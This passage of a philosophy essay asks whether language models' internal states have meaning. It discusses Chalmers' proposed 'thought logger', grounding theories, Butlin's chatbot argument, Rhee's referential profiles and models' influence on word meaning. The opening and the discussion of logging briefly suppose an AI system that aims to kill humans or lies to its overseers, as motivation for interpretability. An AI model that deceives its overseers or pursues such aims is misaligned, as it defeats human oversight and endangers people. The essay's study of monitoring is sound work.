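Chalmers wants interpretability to go beyond single concepts. The same concepts are active in a system that aims to kill humans and in one that aims not to, so researchers need to know a system's whole thoughts and whether each is a belief, a goal or some other attitude. He proposes building a "thought logger", which would use facts about a system's computation to list its attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record that the program has the goal of winning and assigns an 80% probability to winning if it moves its queen to a certain square.

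No method comes close to this yet. The nearest one Chalmers describes is a set of probes by Feng and colleagues, which find the names and countries active in a network and then match each name to a country. For example, the probes can recover from a short text that Greg lives in Italy. They work in miniature worlds where the researchers already know all the facts, and they don't distinguish beliefs from goals.

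Externalism adds a difficulty that better probes wouldn't remove. If what a system believes depends on its environment, the facts about its computation don't determine what should go in the log. Chalmers suggests three ways to deal with this:

- **Add the environment.** The logger would take in facts about the system's surroundings as well as its computation. But it isn't obvious in advance how to describe the surroundings, and sometimes nobody knows the relevant facts.
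- **Log only narrow content.** The two networks of 1750 would then get the same log, since they are alike inside. He thinks that this may be enough for many purposes.
- **Mix the two.** The logger would use facts about the environment where it has them, and elsewhere fall back on a description such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water".

The best of these options depends on what the log is for. Narrow content is probably enough for predicting what a system will do next, since the two networks would behave identically in the same circumstances. It may also be enough for catching a system in a lie, because a liar says what it believes to be false, whether or not it is false. But checking whether a medical system's beliefs are true requires knowing what they are about. If the log records that the patient has "what the writers of my training text called 'arthritis'", someone has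 to find out what those writers called arthritis before they can check the belief.

The fallback descriptions have familiar weaknesses. Burge would extend his argument to "liquid", and it is unclear what place "here" refers to for a model. A network may also process sentences about water without representing anything about where its text came from. Such a description may still be useful as a rough label, and Chalmers claims only that using one usually loses little explanatory power.

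### Causes, function and structure

A log of wide content requires a theory of what makes a network's state about one thing rather than another. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer one in response to what they call the vector grounding problem. Networks compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the problem is to explain how a vector could be about anything in the world independently of how people interpret it. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) accepts that a direct connection with things in the world is what matters, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

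The first of Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions is that the state must carry information about the thing. A text-only model meets this condition indirectly, because people wrote its training text in response to the world. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it.

The second condition is that the state has the function of carrying that information. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood kept creatures with hearts alive. Similarly, a network's state acquires a function if training preserved it because of the information it carried. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers, and accuracy is often one of the criteria. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that states that survive because they help produce true answers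 have the function of tracking facts. A function also makes error possible, since a state can fail to do what training preserved it for.

One could object that raters reward answers they believe, including common misconceptions, so training might give a state the function of tracking raters' opinions. The natural reply is that raters who check their facts are right often enough for the truth to explain much of the reward. That is plausible for questions about capital cities, but less so for questions most people get wrong.

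More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that learning to predict text can be enough by itself in some areas. Their best evidence is a network that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It developed internal states that encode which squares are empty and whose pieces are on the others. When researchers altered these states so that a piece counted as the other player's, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The experiment shows that the network uses information about the board, but the conclusion that its states are about the board, and not just about patterns in lists of moves, comes from the theory. Othello also has strict rules, which most conversation lacks.

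A third approach relies on structure. Researchers gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, examples of colour words paired with the numerical codes that computers use for colours, and it could then give codes for other colour words. The relations among its colour words apparently match the relations among colours. Some researchers go further and propose that large models are converging on the structure of reality, because they found that the models' inner structures grow more alike as the models improve.

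Landau and Keren reply that similar structure doesn't determine what a state represents, because one structure can fit many things. They also report that larger models offer more chances for accidental matches, and that much of the apparent convergence disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for this in 2026.

The two networks of 1750 show how much these approaches differ. Suppose people on each planet also rated their network's answers and happened to give the same ratings.

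| What fixes the feature's content | Network on Earth | Network on Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| **Causes, by way of the text** | H2O | XYZ |
| **Function, if training rewarded true answers** | H2O | XYZ |
| **Function, if training rewarded only correct predictions of text** | patterns in the use of "water" | the same patterns |
| **Structural match alone** | whatever fits the structure | whatever fits the structure |

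The third row depends on the assumption that predicting text never gives a state a function beyond the text. If the Othello argument is correct, this assumption is false. No experiment on the networks could show which row is right, because every experiment would have the same result either way.

The approaches would also disagree about a network without a past. Landau and Keren discuss Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person, created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Suppose a computer fault filled a blank file with numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights. The resulting model would produce fluent English, and researchers would find the usual features in it. On the causal and functional accounts, those features would at first represent nothing. Nicholas Shea, whose theory Landau and Keren favour, accepts this about Swampman, but adds that Swampman would begin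 to acquire content as he learned from his successes and failures.

### A chatbot that asks about rashes

The function of a whole system also matters to an argument that the philosopher Patrick Butlin made in 2021. He concluded that a chatbot could share human concepts but that a pure language model could not:

1. A system represents the things it needs information about in order to do its job.
2. GPT-3's job is to continue text, so it needs information only about words. It can represent the word "rash" but not rashes.
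3. A medical chatbot's job is to find out what is wrong with people, so it needs information about their rashes.
4. If the chatbot can also combine its representations freely, for example by thinking of a swollen ankle as easily as a swollen knee, they are concepts.
5. Other people's use of a word can give a concept its content, even in someone who understands the word incompletely. Never having seen or felt a rash is a kind of incomplete understanding, so the chatbot can have the ordinary concept of a rash.

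GPT-3 answered about 64% of the questions in a trivia test correctly. Butlin thought information about which sentences are common explained this better than the idea that GPT-3 represented more than words. It might complete "The king before John was" with "Richard I" because people often write that. It didn't matter that somebody could use GPT-3 for medical advice, because a possible use isn't always the function that explains why a thing is the way it is. People can use a chair as a ladder, for example, but that use doesn't explain how the chair got its shape.

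Butlin considered three accounts of how people share concepts and argued that a chatbot could meet the requirements of each. It could adjust its use of a word to match that of people who know better, for example by no longer calling a felt-tip mark a "tattoo" after a user corrects it. It could treat its own concept and the public word as standing for the same thing, without needing a reason. Or it could rely on what people tell it, so that its representation of headaches becomes active when a user reports one. The headache example reverses the usual kind of incomplete understanding, because the chatbot might know everything in the textbooks about headaches but never have had one.

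The fifth step applies Burge's argument and is only as good as that argument. The contrast between the second and third steps is more dated. Developers now commonly train a network first to predict text and then to give accurate answers or complete tasks, so Butlin's distinction between two kinds of system often applies to two stages in the training of one system. Many models also act as agents that search for documents, run programs and check whether the result works. By Butlin's own reasoning, a system trained to do these things has a job outside language and needs information about more than words. A general-purpose model that someone merely asks about a rash is a harder case. Its medical use affects the content of its internal states only if training for that use, or for accuracy in general, helped shape those states.

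Agents also make it less clear which system has the concept. An agent may combine a model with a memory, a search tool and a planning program, and Coelho Mollo and Millière, looking back in 2026 on their paper, ask whether content belongs to the model, the whole arrangement or some part of it. The same question arises for deference. The arthritis patient keeps his doctor's correction after he goes home, but when a user corrects a model about tattoos, the weights normally don't change, and the correction lasts only for the conversation unless the agent stores it. So the system that defers to an expert, as the patient defers to his doctor, may be the model and its memory together.

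Coelho Mollo and Millière see a clearer change in robots. They still deny that a robot body is enough by itself, but some recent models learn from images, movements and the success of their actions together. Training preserves at least some of these models' inner states because those states help the robot act successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that a network's states may track things that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept. In that case, "water" might be the nearest English label for a feature and still be wrong.

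### From a chain of speakers to a working concept

An externalist can explain why a model's word "Paris" is connected to the French capital without explaining how the model uses the word sensibly. Rhee (2026) argues in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that this account of inherited reference is incomplete, because something inside the model has to make the inherited connection guide what it writes.

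Rhee proposes that people refer to Paris through a "referential profile", an organized set of ways to describe the city, tell it apart from other things, draw conclusions about it and correct mistakes. Speakers use only part of the profile at a time. Questions about capitals and about the Louvre draw on different parts, and a mention of Paris, Texas, should draw on a different profile. Human writing contains traces of these profiles, and training turns them into patterns spread across a network's weights. Rhee concludes that a model may have a derivative form of reference, without human perception, memory or understanding.

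Rhee acknowledges that the evidence for this is indirect. Features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge show that networks have stable patterns connected with particular things and that these patterns affect what the networks write, but they don't show that reference requires such patterns.

The example of Luke, the logic student, suggests that a word's profile doesn't determine what it refers to, at least for people. He has almost no profile of Peano but still refers to him. The two networks of 1750 would have exactly the same profile for "water", so if their words refer to different liquids, the profile can't explain the difference. Rhee's proposal works better as an account of competence. It helps explain why a model can answer questions about Paris and a parrot can't, while the history of the word explains which city the answers are about. Interpretability researchers can look inside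 the network for the profile, but not for the word's history.

### When people take a model's word for it

People's use of words influences models, and *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) draws attention to influence in the opposite direction. If the content of people's words depends on their community's practices, as Putnam and Burge argued, then a technology that takes part in those practices can change that content. This could happen even if a model's words meant nothing, as long as people treated them as meaningful and repeated them. It also doesn't require training a new model on the changed usage.

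There is good evidence that models contribute to what people read. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates that writers used language models for at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024 and, by late 2024, for about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases. A study of unscripted speech found that words typical of chatbots had become more frequent since ChatGPT's release, and that people pick up a chatbot's word choices after brief exposure.

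None of this shows a change in meaning, as Liapis and Panagopoulos recognize. People can say "delve" more often without changing what counts as delving. The two distinguish a regularity, which is a pattern in what people say, from a norm, which people use to correct one another. Only a change in norms would alter what Burge's patient believes. So far, the claim that models might cause such a change rests on argument rather than empirical evidence.

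Suppose the patient asks a chatbot about his thigh. If it correctly tells him that doctors use "arthritis" only for joints, and he gives up his belief, the chatbot has served as a dictionary, and doctors still set the standard. If it tells him that arthritis can occur in the thigh, he has learned something false from a bad source, like the student whose teacher was wrong about synecdoches. For the chatbot to help set the standard, people would have to keep following it after learning that doctors disagreed, or doctors would have to adopt its use. "Arthritis" would then change its meaning, much as "planet" did in 2006. Researchers could look for early signs of this by telling people that a chatbot and a specialist apply a word differently, and asking which of them made a mistake.

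How much a model could change a word's meaning depends on the word. If chatbots led people to misapply "gold", a chemist could still point out the difference between the metals. Doctors could likewise check uses of "arthritis" by examining inflamed joints. But the correct use of "brisket" depends only on what butchers and cooks accept, so if enough of them learned the word from a model that misused it, the model's use would become correct.
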